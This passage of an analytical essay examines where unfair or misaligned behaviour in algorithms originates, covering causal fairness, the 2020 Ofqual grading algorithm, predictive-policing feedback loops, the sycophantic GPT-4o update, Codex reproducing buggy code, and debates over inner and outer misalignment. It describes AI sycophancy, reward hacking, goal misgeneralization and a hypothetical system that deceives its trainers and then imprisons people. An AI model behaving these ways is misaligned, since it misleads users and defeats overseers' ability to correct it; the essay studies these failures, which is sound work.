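Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which researchers can make, such as putting a different name on a job application. Traag and Waltman concede that it is hard to say what should change along with a person's sex, but they don't think this is a reason to abandon research on bias.

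The reply is strongest for the part of the diagram inside a trained model, where a developer can change the entry for sex in an applicant's file, leave every other entry alone and see whether the score moves. The objection is stronger for what happened before the file existed, such as how sex affected the applicant's education. The objection also affects how we interpret the test. A model could ignore the entry for sex and still give a lower score to anyone who had captained a women's chess team, and the developer would have to decide whether that counts as responding to sex.

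### Can a causal rule make everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, examine what happens when an institution adopts causal definitions of fairness as rules. They simulated 100,000 college applicants, some from a group with fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower average test scores. For each rule, they looked for the admissions policy that followed it and best served a mixture of more graduates and more diversity. In every case, a policy that broke the rule produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

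Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, because the college had to admit everyone with the same probability, as in a lottery. To see why, let d(x) be the chance of admission for an applicant with race and test score x, and let x* be the applicant with the highest chance. The rule requires that

d(x*) = Σ d(x) P(x | x*),

where the sum runs over the applicants in the other group and P(x | x*) is the probability that x* would have been like x with a different race. The right-hand side is an average, and an average can equal the maximum only if everything in it does. If every score in the other group was possible for x*, everyone in that group must therefore have the highest chance too. Every remaining applicant's chance must also equal an average over that group, so the whole college ends up with one chance for all.

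"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences" proves that for almost every distribution of applicants, most of the causal fairness rules it studies lead to policies that every decision-maker in a broad class would reject. Members of this class may disagree about how much diversity is worth but otherwise rank applicants in the same way. The class does not include every applicant, or people who think equal treatment matters more than its results.

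The lottery also depends on how race affects test scores. If race lowered every score in one group by ten points, the college could satisfy the rule by setting that group's threshold ten points lower. One of the models that Kusner and colleagues fitted to the law students makes this kind of assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely, and they are probably right about test scores.

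Their argument is a good reason not to impose these definitions mechanically, but it is not an objection to using causal models for diagnosis. An analyst can find that most of a gap runs through a degree without requiring the company to eliminate that route. They themselves recommend using causal reasoning to predict the consequences of different policies before choosing one.

### The diagram is an assumption

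All these methods start from an assumed causal diagram, and several diagrams can fit the same data. For example, if the women who applied to each Berkeley department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates within departments would conceal discrimination. The breakdown into routes would then be wrong, no matter how many applications were analyzed.

Claims about individuals are even harder to check. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind them are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable. Suppose researchers send a company applications with randomly assigned sexes, and it accepts 49% of the "women" and 51% of the "men". Sex may have mattered for only 2% of applicants, who would have been accepted only as men. Or it may have decided every application, with 49% of applicants acceptable only as women and the other 51% only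 as men. Both cases would produce the same result, so the experiment establishes the average effect, which is enough for a breakdown by routes, but not whether any particular applicant would have received a different decision as the other sex.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models because they make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. This is a fair point, because anyone who compares admission rates within departments has already assumed something about why people apply where they do. But an explicit assumption can still be false. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating the models as provisional and mention a method for making predictions approximately fair under several competing models at once.

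### Swapping training stages

Researchers who study how a language model was trained need fewer of these assumptions, because they can change one stage and rerun it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for cognitive biases, systematic departures from rational judgment. For example, a model with a framing bias might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

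They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both of the datasets developers had originally used for them, Tulu-2 and Flan respectively, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. They then measured 32 biases in each model by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt designed to trigger the bias. Similar biases in models fine-tuned on the same data would suggest that the biases came from that data, while similar biases in models with the same base would suggest that they came from pretraining.

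The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. On average, models with different bases were 12% further apart in their biases than models with the same base. Models with different fine-tuning data were only 4% further apart than models with the same data. The researchers also used a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when groups overlap. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base and 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data. Both scores are low, so even models with the same base differed a great deal. The base model also mattered more in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned.

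Some biases had pointed in opposite directions in the original fine-tuned models. For example, belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, was 0.50 for T5 and −0.32 for OLMo on valid arguments. After the swap, most models kept the direction associated with their base model.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases originate mainly in pretraining. However, belief bias was barely visible before fine-tuning, with scores of −0.03 for T5 and 0.04 for OLMo. Fine-tuning seems to have brought the biases out, while the base model largely determined what they would be. That fits elicitation better than the idea that pretraining alone produced them.

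The answer also depends on the behavior. In Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini, two of the three traits came mainly through the fine-tuning responses.

The swap also cannot isolate the effect of pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture too. Isolating it would require pretraining the same architecture on different texts and then fine-tuning both versions on the same data, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

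## Is the fault in the decision to deploy?

A model that accurately copies past decisions can be useful for studying them but harmful for making new ones. The admissions program at St George's was good evidence of the selection panel's discrimination, but the school used it to decide whom to interview.

The decision to deploy is at fault if even the best available model would have treated people wrongly, because no model should then have been used for that decision. If a better model would have made the use acceptable, as a better label largely did for the hospital algorithm, the main fault is in the model or its training. The fault doesn't always lie in deployment just because a model of past patterns harms nobody until somebody acts on it. Every harm a model does passes through some use, so the same reasoning would blame deployment for a bad label or a bad reward.

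### Grading pupils by their schools' past results

Britain cancelled its exams in 2020 and replaced them with grades, including for A-levels, which universities use to select students. In England, the education secretary told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to arrange calculated grades with a national distribution similar to that of earlier years.

Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how the algorithm used the rankings. For each school and subject, it started from the A-level grades of the previous three years. It then adjusted them for any difference between the current pupils and the earlier ones in their exam results at 16. The predicted share of pupils with grade k or better was

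P_k = c_k + r(q_k − p_k).

Here c_k is the share of the school's past pupils who reached that grade. The predictions q_k for current pupils and p_k for past pupils come from the national relationship between results at 16 and A-level grades. The factor r is the proportion of current or past pupils, whichever is lower, whose earlier results Ofqual could match.

In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils got an A*, the top grade. The current pupils did better at 16 than the past pupils, so the national relationship predicts 6.5% for them and 5.2% for the past pupils. With r = 0.89, the school's prediction becomes 6.7 + 0.89 × 1.3 = 7.9%. The school has 35 pupils, so the top three in the teachers' ranking get an A*, the next five get an A, and so on down to the last pupil, who gets no grade. A final step shifts the grade boundaries to fit national predictions. This calculation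 doesn't use the grades the teachers proposed.

Stinson's remark that a school with no past A* could not receive one is slightly too strong, because better results at 16 could raise the prediction above zero. But if the school in the example had never had an A*, the same improvement would have raised the prediction to only 1.2% of 35 pupils, or 0.4 of a pupil, which rounds to none.

Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades where a school had few pupils in a subject, because no statistical model works well for very small groups. Teachers' grades were usually generous, and private schools often have small classes. Compared with 2019, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

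When the results came out in August, 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, and only 2.2% were higher. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all results were lower by two grades or more.

### Right in total, wrong for the pupil

Ofqual had good reasons not to accept the teachers' grades. The share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and pupils at cautious schools would have lost out to pupils at generous ones. The algorithm had also performed fairly well on data from 2019. At schools with at least ten entrants, more than 90% of its grades were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 subjects. But a B given to a pupil who would have earned an A is also within one grade, and a pupil who needs that A could lose a university place. Ofqual also calculated these figures on the assumption that schools rank their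 pupils correctly.

Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, illustrated the problem for members of Parliament in the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020). He imagined 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would not get an A in the exam, so a system that has to match normal results must give 200 of them a B.

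Suppose the rankings contain no information about which 200 pupils would have missed an A. Then 160 of the pupils who get a B would have earned an A, and 160 of the 800 who get an A would not have. The number of As is right, but 320 pupils have the wrong grade. Giving everyone an A would produce only 200 wrong grades, though it would inflate the results. Teachers' rankings surely contain some information, so the real error rate would be lower. But no algorithm could determine how a pupil would have done in an exam that never took place.

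Ofqual judged fairness to groups largely by whether the gaps between their grades had grown. Relative to the teachers' grades, the algorithm cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for poorer pupils and 8.3 for richer ones. Ofqual replied that the final grades were what mattered, and that their gaps were close to those of earlier years. It thus treated the faithful reproduction of existing gaps as evidence that the system worked. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that regulators across the UK had checked their results mostly in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades before release. It advised public bodies to ask whether a model would be acceptable even if it were "right".

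Ofqual had foreseen that strong pupils at weak schools would suffer, and planned to handle their cases through appeals. *Ex-Ofqual chair* (Booth, 2021) reports that Taylor later admitted the regulator knew "in many cases people would be given the wrong grade". In a letter that Civil Service World's *A-Level row* quotes, he wrote that the approach lost public confidence even where it was "operating exactly as we had intended it to". Four days after the results, the authorities gave way to protests. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

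Stinson is partly right to locate the fault in the model, since one tied less closely to the school's record would have helped some exceptional pupils. But Ofqual tested about a dozen algorithms, and all of them lacked a fair test of what each pupil could do. A forecast of a school's results is a sound basis for planning university places but not for awarding a pupil's qualification, so the fault is better located in the decision to use it for qualifications.

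Ofqual did not make that decision alone. Taylor told the committee that Ofqual had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and that the education secretary chose calculated grades without consulting it further. He also argued that the algorithm gave private schools less of an advantage than the teachers' grades did. If he is right, withdrawing the algorithm corrected many individual injustices but made the results less fair between schools.

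### How patrols create crime records

The A-level algorithm graded pupils once, but other systems run every day, and what people do with today's predictions determines tomorrow's training data. In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police patrol there. The officers record the crimes they find, and those records go into the next forecast.

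Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this process in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using drug crime in Oakland, California. Two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. But when the researchers applied a national health survey to a simulated population of Oakland, drug use appeared much more evenly spread. They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor, on the police records for 2011. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black people at roughly twice the rate for white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

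To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that the police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted, with increasing confidence, that most crime would occur in the places the police were already targeting. The researchers concluded that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no PredPol predictions, so it cannot show what happened in the company's client cities. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crime because the police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defense of the product, but in making it, PredPol concedes that records shaped by police choices make poor training data.

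Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn of colored balls. Suppose a town has one police officer and two districts, A and B, with the same amount of crime. The urn starts with one red ball for A and one black ball for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district it stands for. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn.

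Suppose the first crime turns up in A. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the chance that A gets the next patrol rises from one half to two thirds. If the next crime also turns up in A, that chance rises to three quarters. Nothing corrects the drift, because the officer learns nothing about B while patrolling A. The split eventually settles at a random value. Because the urn started with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one district will end up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

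Old records have a lasting effect too. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because the police used to patrol A more often, A's long-run share of patrols will average 60% and usually fall between 50% and 70%, however many years of data the police collect.

A small real difference in crime makes the result more extreme. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the patrols start evenly divided, A accounts for 10 of every 21 new records, or 47.6%, so its share of patrols begins to fall. With fewer patrols, A accounts for a still smaller share of the records. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol.

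Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because they also come from districts without a patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally, A's share settles at 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. But if the rates are 10% and 20%, A has a third of the crime and ends up with only 27% of the patrols. Both figures also depend on the generous assumption that residents report crime equally well in both districts. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore and found that they were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

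After a few years, the records used by such software will be lopsided because the police patrolled according to earlier forecasts. An auditor may well blame the data, and a retraining test would seem to confirm this, because balanced records would produce balanced patrols. But in the town with equal crime, every record is true, since the officer really found each recorded crime. The mistake was to use the forecasts to choose where the officer looked and then treat what the officer found as a measure of crime.

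The repair can still be made in the data. Ensign and colleagues show that adjusting the records before they reach the software can stop the runaway loop. The adjustment gives less weight to crimes discovered where patrols are more frequent. If A gets three quarters of the patrols, a crime discovered there should count a third as much as one discovered in B.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In the GPT-4o case, a fault began in training, and the decision to release the model allowed it to reach users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of the model in ChatGPT, and it turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

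OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had held sycophancy in check.

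Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured it. The company chose the good results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, which it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

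The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both depended on whether people liked the answers. A company has the same problem if it tests a hiring model on records with the same wrong labels as its training data. The testers' impressions were more independent, which was a reason to give them more weight.

A better balance of rewards would probably have made the update safe to release, so the main fault was in the objective. But the release took the flattery from a model that few people had used to a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI has since promised to change how it uses feedback and to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch.

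### Liability without a technical diagnosis

Courts often have to assign responsibility before anyone knows which part of a system produced a pattern. Under the American rule on disparate impact, which goes back to the *Griggs* case, a rejected job applicant must show that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, but need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

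The applicant normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the gap. But if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the Civil Rights Act lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. So the applicant may not have to show whether the fault lay in the data, the label or the employer's cutoff, which can widen a gap by itself. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. His order did not repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue.

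*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and every employer turned him down. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the work of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 the court let his age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does. But a supplier can no longer assume that leaving the hiring decisions to its customers protects it from such claims.

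The European Union's AI Act assigns duties in advance to the "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it professionally. For high-risk uses, which include hiring and grading students, providers must examine their training data for bias and plan for foreseeable misuse. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also guard against feedback loops. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool can become the provider. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

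The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one if the victim shows that it is likely. A patient injured by medical software might therefore win without learning whether the software's data or its objective was wrong. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination as such, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws.

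### Does blaming deployment excuse developers?

The developer of a general-purpose model could use the argument about deployment as an excuse, saying that it only supplied the model and a customer chose how to use it. A developer cannot foresee every use, but it can foresee the main kinds. OpenAI wrote that deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus" when it released the GPT-4o update, and that such use had been less common a year earlier. But a company that offers conversation to hundreds of millions of people can expect some of them to ask about their marriages or their health. OpenAI was also already studying emotional reliance on its models, so the risk is hard to call unforeseeable.

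Developers also have information that their customers lack. A hospital that builds an advice service on another company's model can test the answers, but it usually can't inspect the rewards used in training or retrain the model with one of them removed. The hospital does know who its patients are and what will happen if they follow bad advice. Blaming only the hospital would leave nobody responsible for checks that only the developer can make.

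In *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, Charley Johnson (2023) questions the search for where a fault lies. "We aren't 'locating' problems, we're creating them," he writes, drawing on the communications scholar Mike Ananny. Ananny served on a University of Southern California task force that examined software for detecting cheating in online exams. The software had a higher error rate for students with darker skin. One could blame the datasets and models, the assumption that every student has a quiet room, the teachers who accepted the software's warnings without question, or a university that had long relied on large classes and few staff.

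Johnson is right that these descriptions lead to different remedies and give different people the authority to act, but that doesn't make them all equally true. The university could have students with lighter and darker skin take the same test in identical quiet rooms. If the gap in errors remained, noise at home could not be the whole explanation. If it disappeared, better face recognition would probably not help much. An experiment like this can establish which causes contribute, but not which ones the university should change. If the university treats the errors purely as a software fault, the vendor may fix the face recognition while the large classes and the uncritical use of warnings continue.

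## Does faithful learning count as misalignment?

The choice of description also matters to AI safety researchers, who call a system misaligned when it does something other than what people want. A model that copies its training data exactly is hard to classify this way, because it has done what training rewarded but may still have produced something nobody wanted.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described Codex, an OpenAI model they had built by fine-tuning GPT models on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. When the code in its prompt contained bugs, Codex wrote buggier code even though it could write better code, and they called this misalignment.

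### Buggy code after buggy code

Their test used 158 short programming problems. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug that lets the program run but give a wrong answer. One of these functions lists the planets that orbit between two others. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the first planet is nearer to the Sun.

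Codex then solved each problem after being given three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none. It wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was larger in larger models. A comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also wrote significantly worse code with no examples than with correct ones.

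A good predictor should expect more bugs from an author whose earlier code is buggy. Suppose half the programmers who publish code are careful and make a mistake in 10% of their functions, while the other half make one in 40%. A model that has seen none of an author's work should expect a bug 25% of the time. After three correct functions it should lower this to 17%, and after three buggy ones it should raise it to 40%, because the author is almost certainly one of the careless ones. A larger model is probably better at noticing bugs, so it would tell the two kinds of author apart more reliably.

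Chen and colleagues did not measure how often bugs follow bugs in public code, so we can't tell whether Codex reproduced this pattern at its original strength. They thought confusion from unfamiliar prompts was unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of such bugs.

### What "capable" and "chooses" mean

Informally, Chen and colleagues call a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task we want it to do but "chooses" not to do it. If it lacks the ability, it is just incompetent, as GPT-3 presumably was when it got the product of 1,241 and 123 wrong. On this view, faithful imitation can be misalignment. Codex was misaligned, and a perfect predictor of public code would be too.

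The word "chooses" suggests an intention, and the researchers themselves say it is unclear whether models like Codex have any. Their more precise definition leaves the word out. A model is misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, provided that it is capable of two things:

- producing the output the user would prefer
- telling situations in which the user wants that output from situations in which the user wants the other one

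The second condition matters because some users want buggy code, for instance to teach debugging. Codex wrote better code after correct examples, which is good evidence that it met the first condition. For the second, the researchers only assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognize a request for correct code.

Without "chooses", the definition depends heavily on "capable". Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it can be made to do the task by prompting, or by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, though they don't say how much less. Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in a slightly larger set on its first attempt, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and any attempt that passed the tests counted. If one success in 100 attempts shows capability, Codex was capable of solving about 58% of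 the problems it failed on its first attempt. But identifying the right attempt required information from the tests that the model didn't have, so it seems better to call most of these failures incompetence.

The definition also has the odd consequence that a model can become more useful and more misaligned at the same time. Suppose a small model writes correct code 10% of the time after good examples and 9% after buggy ones, while a large model manages 30% and 20%. The large model helps someone with buggy code more than twice as often, yet the gap between its two rates is ten times as wide. Chen and colleagues accept this because they were looking for problems that will not go away as models improve. They expected more data, more parameters and longer training to make this one worse.

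Calling Codex misaligned leaves open where to repair it. The researchers suggest removing buggy code from the training data, rewarding correct code, and labeling the training code by quality so that users can ask for the best. The first two became common ways of improving coding models, so we can infer little from a test of Codex about how often current assistants copy a user's bugs.

### Outer and inner misalignment

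Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed terms for where a misalignment arises. They considered models that are themselves optimizers, meaning that the models search for actions that score well on an objective represented inside them. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the problem of making the objective inside the model match the training objective.

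Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and both earn the full reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, an agent that looks for red things will skillfully go to the wrong place. This is an inner failure because the reward was right.

It is unclear whether Codex searches for anything in this sense, and a program that predicts medical costs almost certainly doesn't. Shah, Varma and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and their definition doesn't require a model to represent any goal internally. They say a model's goal has misgeneralized if the model could achieve the intended goal in a new situation but behaves as though it had a different one, despite correct feedback in training.

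In one of their examples, an agent earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and during training a second player showed it the order. When they replaced this player with one that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties, although it could see them. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralization, because a stuck agent isn't competently pursuing anything.

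Shah and colleagues also distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behavior. Outer misalignment is a difference between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a difference between the design and revealed ones.

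A model that faithfully reproduces what it was trained on can therefore be misaligned only in the outer sense. The designers of the hospital algorithm wanted to find patients who needed care, but they trained it to predict costs, and it predicted them well. Its behavior matched the design objective, so the only mismatch was between that objective and the ideal one.

Classifying a failure requires knowing what training rewarded, which can be difficult even for the people involved. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave a user detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred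 answers like this one, in which case the model had learned correctly from their feedback. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labelers had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

### If training succeeds, is every failure outer?

In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that inner misalignment matters only when training fails to find the best solution. Suppose training looks for the policy

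π* = argmax E[Σ rₜ | π],

where a policy π is a rule for choosing actions, rₜ is the reward at step t, and the average E covers the situations that occur in training. Now suppose the trained policy behaves badly in deployment. If it does maximize this average, then the rewards and the training situations allowed a bad policy to get the highest score, and Wentworth calls that an outer failure. If it doesn't, training stopped short of the optimum. With perfect optimization only the first possibility remains, even for a model that behaves well in training just to deceive its developers.

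Other researchers objected that deployment always differs from training in some way, so on this definition almost every failure would be outer. The agent that looks for red things would count as an outer failure too, because the mazes never gave it a reason to prefer doors.

Evan Hubinger, who was first author on the 2019 paper, replied that outer alignment concerns only the objective. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. The data includes everything the model will encounter in deployment, so an agent that looks for red things would lose reward in the maze with the blue door. That agent isn't optimal, so its failure is not an outer alignment failure. A deceptive model also has to misbehave somewhere, so deception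 is never an outer alignment failure either.

Wentworth answered that infinite data do not remove the problem, because the proportion of data from each source still matters. His example was medical scans that look the same, though only some of the patients have cancer. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain kind of scan have cancer at the hospital that supplied the training data, but only 40% at the hospital that uses the model. If the model cannot tell the hospitals apart and half the data come from each, the prediction with the lowest log loss is 55%, which is wrong for both hospitals however many scans there are. The objection is sound, because performing optimally on all the data has no definite meaning for uncertain outcomes until someone decides what share of the data comes from each source.

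Wentworth later attributed much of the disagreement to different uses of the same words. The choice between the definitions hardly matters for faithful copying, because the training objective is at fault under either one. A model that perfectly predicts the decisions of managers who favor men will still favor men, even if it learns from infinitely many of those decisions. The choice does matter for failures of generalization, as when models that learned to write insecure code then praised Nazis. Wentworth would blame the choice of training examples, while Hubinger would call this a failure of robustness if the objective itself was sound.

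### One scenario, two answers

Rohin Shah, the goal misgeneralization paper's first author, tested whether researchers apply these terms consistently. He described an AI system that writes changes to computer programs. Human programmers check each change and reward the system by accepting the useful ones. The programmers never make a mistake during training. After deployment, the system imprisons people and forces them to spend their days accepting useless changes. Shah then described the same events but added that the system had known it was in training and had written useful changes only to win people's trust.

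He asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about both versions. Most called the first outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second version only adds detail to the first. If that detail makes the failure clearly inner, the first version should be at least ambiguous.

The researchers' answers would be consistent if they assumed that a story involves no deception unless it mentions some, and they may have. Shah doubts this, because people often describe what an AI system does without saying how it reasons, so readers can infer little from the omission. He is less sure that researchers stay confused when they have time to think, since those in the poll changed their minds quickly once they discussed the question. The poll was small and informal, so it is better evidence that the terms are easy to confuse than that experts cannot use them.

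He considered three ways to make the classification precise and rejected them all. One was to compare the ideal, design and revealed objectives, as his own paper had done. In the scenario, the design objective could be "write changes that programmers judge useful" or "get programmers to click accept". To choose between them, we would have to know how the programmers would have rewarded a useless change accepted by a prisoner, but the two objectives always agreed in training, so that case never arose. One researcher added that a reward nobody ever gave cannot have influenced the model, so it makes little sense to use it to classify the model's failures.

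Another approach is to look only at the feedback the model received. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if it was good but the model generalized badly. This helps developers choose a repair, since they can improve the feedback in the first case and broaden the training situations in the second. But the classification depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful changes, both versions of the story are inner failures. If it means rewarding useful changes written for the right reasons, the second version becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded a deceiver.

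The last approach is to look for the main cause. Shah finds this more sensible but hard to make precise, because bad feedback and bad generalization often both contribute, and neither is clearly the main cause.

He accepts that some cases are clear. The reward was at fault in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent that earned points for hitting targets went in circles hitting them and never finished the race. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training, and the agent later ran to the far end even when the coin was elsewhere. For everything in between, he recommends using the two ideas to plan training instead of to sort failures. Developers would decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, and search for new situations in which the system still behaves badly.

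That is good advice for someone building a system, but it is less helpful to someone trying to find the source of an unwanted pattern in an existing one.

### Counting the corrections

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo (2022) proposes identifying the main cause of misbehavior by measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent it. If correcting a few training examples would have had a large effect, the failure is clearly outer. If the model was so inclined toward the behavior that almost no correction would have prevented it, the failure is clearly inner. He suggests that methods for tracing outputs to training examples might provide the measurement.

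Researchers have since run experiments of roughly this kind. In Goodfire's work on OLMo 2, removing about 8% of the preference pairs got rid of most of the harmful answers. By Ngo's test, this is mostly an outer failure, though 8% amounted to 30,000 pairs and some of the behavior remained.

In Rosser and Lee's filtering experiments on OLMo 3, by contrast, removing the traced examples was mostly no better than removing random ones, except for refusals. Considering fine-tuning alone, these behaviors look like inner failures, since the model tended toward them whatever the examples contained. But the tendency probably came from earlier training, which also used text that people selected and a loss that people chose. If pretraining and mid-training count as part of the training signal, the behaviors would be outer failures, because correcting that text might have prevented them.

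So the answer depends on which training stage we treat as the start. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded base model can reasonably treat the model's existing habits as given, but the developer that pretrained it can't. Most of these behaviors, such as using bold text, are harmless, so calling them failures of either kind assumes that somebody objects to them.

Another difficulty with Ngo's test is that the number of examples a correction changes is a poor measure of how hard the correction is. Changing the hospital algorithm's label from costs to illness alters every patient's record but takes a single decision. The bad career advice that made OLMo 3 misaligned was redundant, so correcting a few examples would have achieved almost nothing, but anyone who knew the cause could have discarded the whole file. The effort a correction takes would be a better measure.

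The test also measures how easily developers can prevent a behavior, which is closer to the behavior's repair point than to its origin. Ngo notes in a footnote that if developers learn to reward a model's internal activations as well as its outputs, they will be able to prevent more failures, and more failures will count as outer. He regards this as an advantage, because turning an inner failure into an outer one is progress toward fixing it. That is reasonable for a measure of what developers can repair, but inventing a better remedy does not change a behavior's origin.

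### Aligned with whom?

These definitions also differ in whose wishes they refer to. Chen and colleagues compare the model's output with what the user would prefer. Hubinger and colleagues refer to the programmers' intentions, and Shah and colleagues to the designers'. This difference matters little for buggy code, because users and developers both want code that works.

Whose preferences count matters a great deal for the harmful requests to OLMo 2. If a user asks for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, and the model complies, it does what the user prefers. Read literally, the Codex definition would not count this as misalignment, even though the model acts against the competitor's interests and presumably against what its developers intended.

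In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI system could be aligned with. It could follow people's instructions, or do what they meant by them. It could satisfy the preferences their behavior reveals, or those they would have if they were rational and well informed. It could serve their interests, or act according to moral values. Each can conflict with the others, and each leaves open whose instructions, preferences or interests count.

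Faithful learning counts as alignment most clearly when the standard is revealed preferences. The admissions program at St George's closely matched the preferences the selection panel had revealed in its gradings, including its preference against women and applicants from ethnic minorities. By that standard, the program was well aligned with the panel, but few people would consider that a defense of it. The panel's members might have rejected the pattern if they had seen it in a table, and the applicants' interests did not depend on what the panel preferred.

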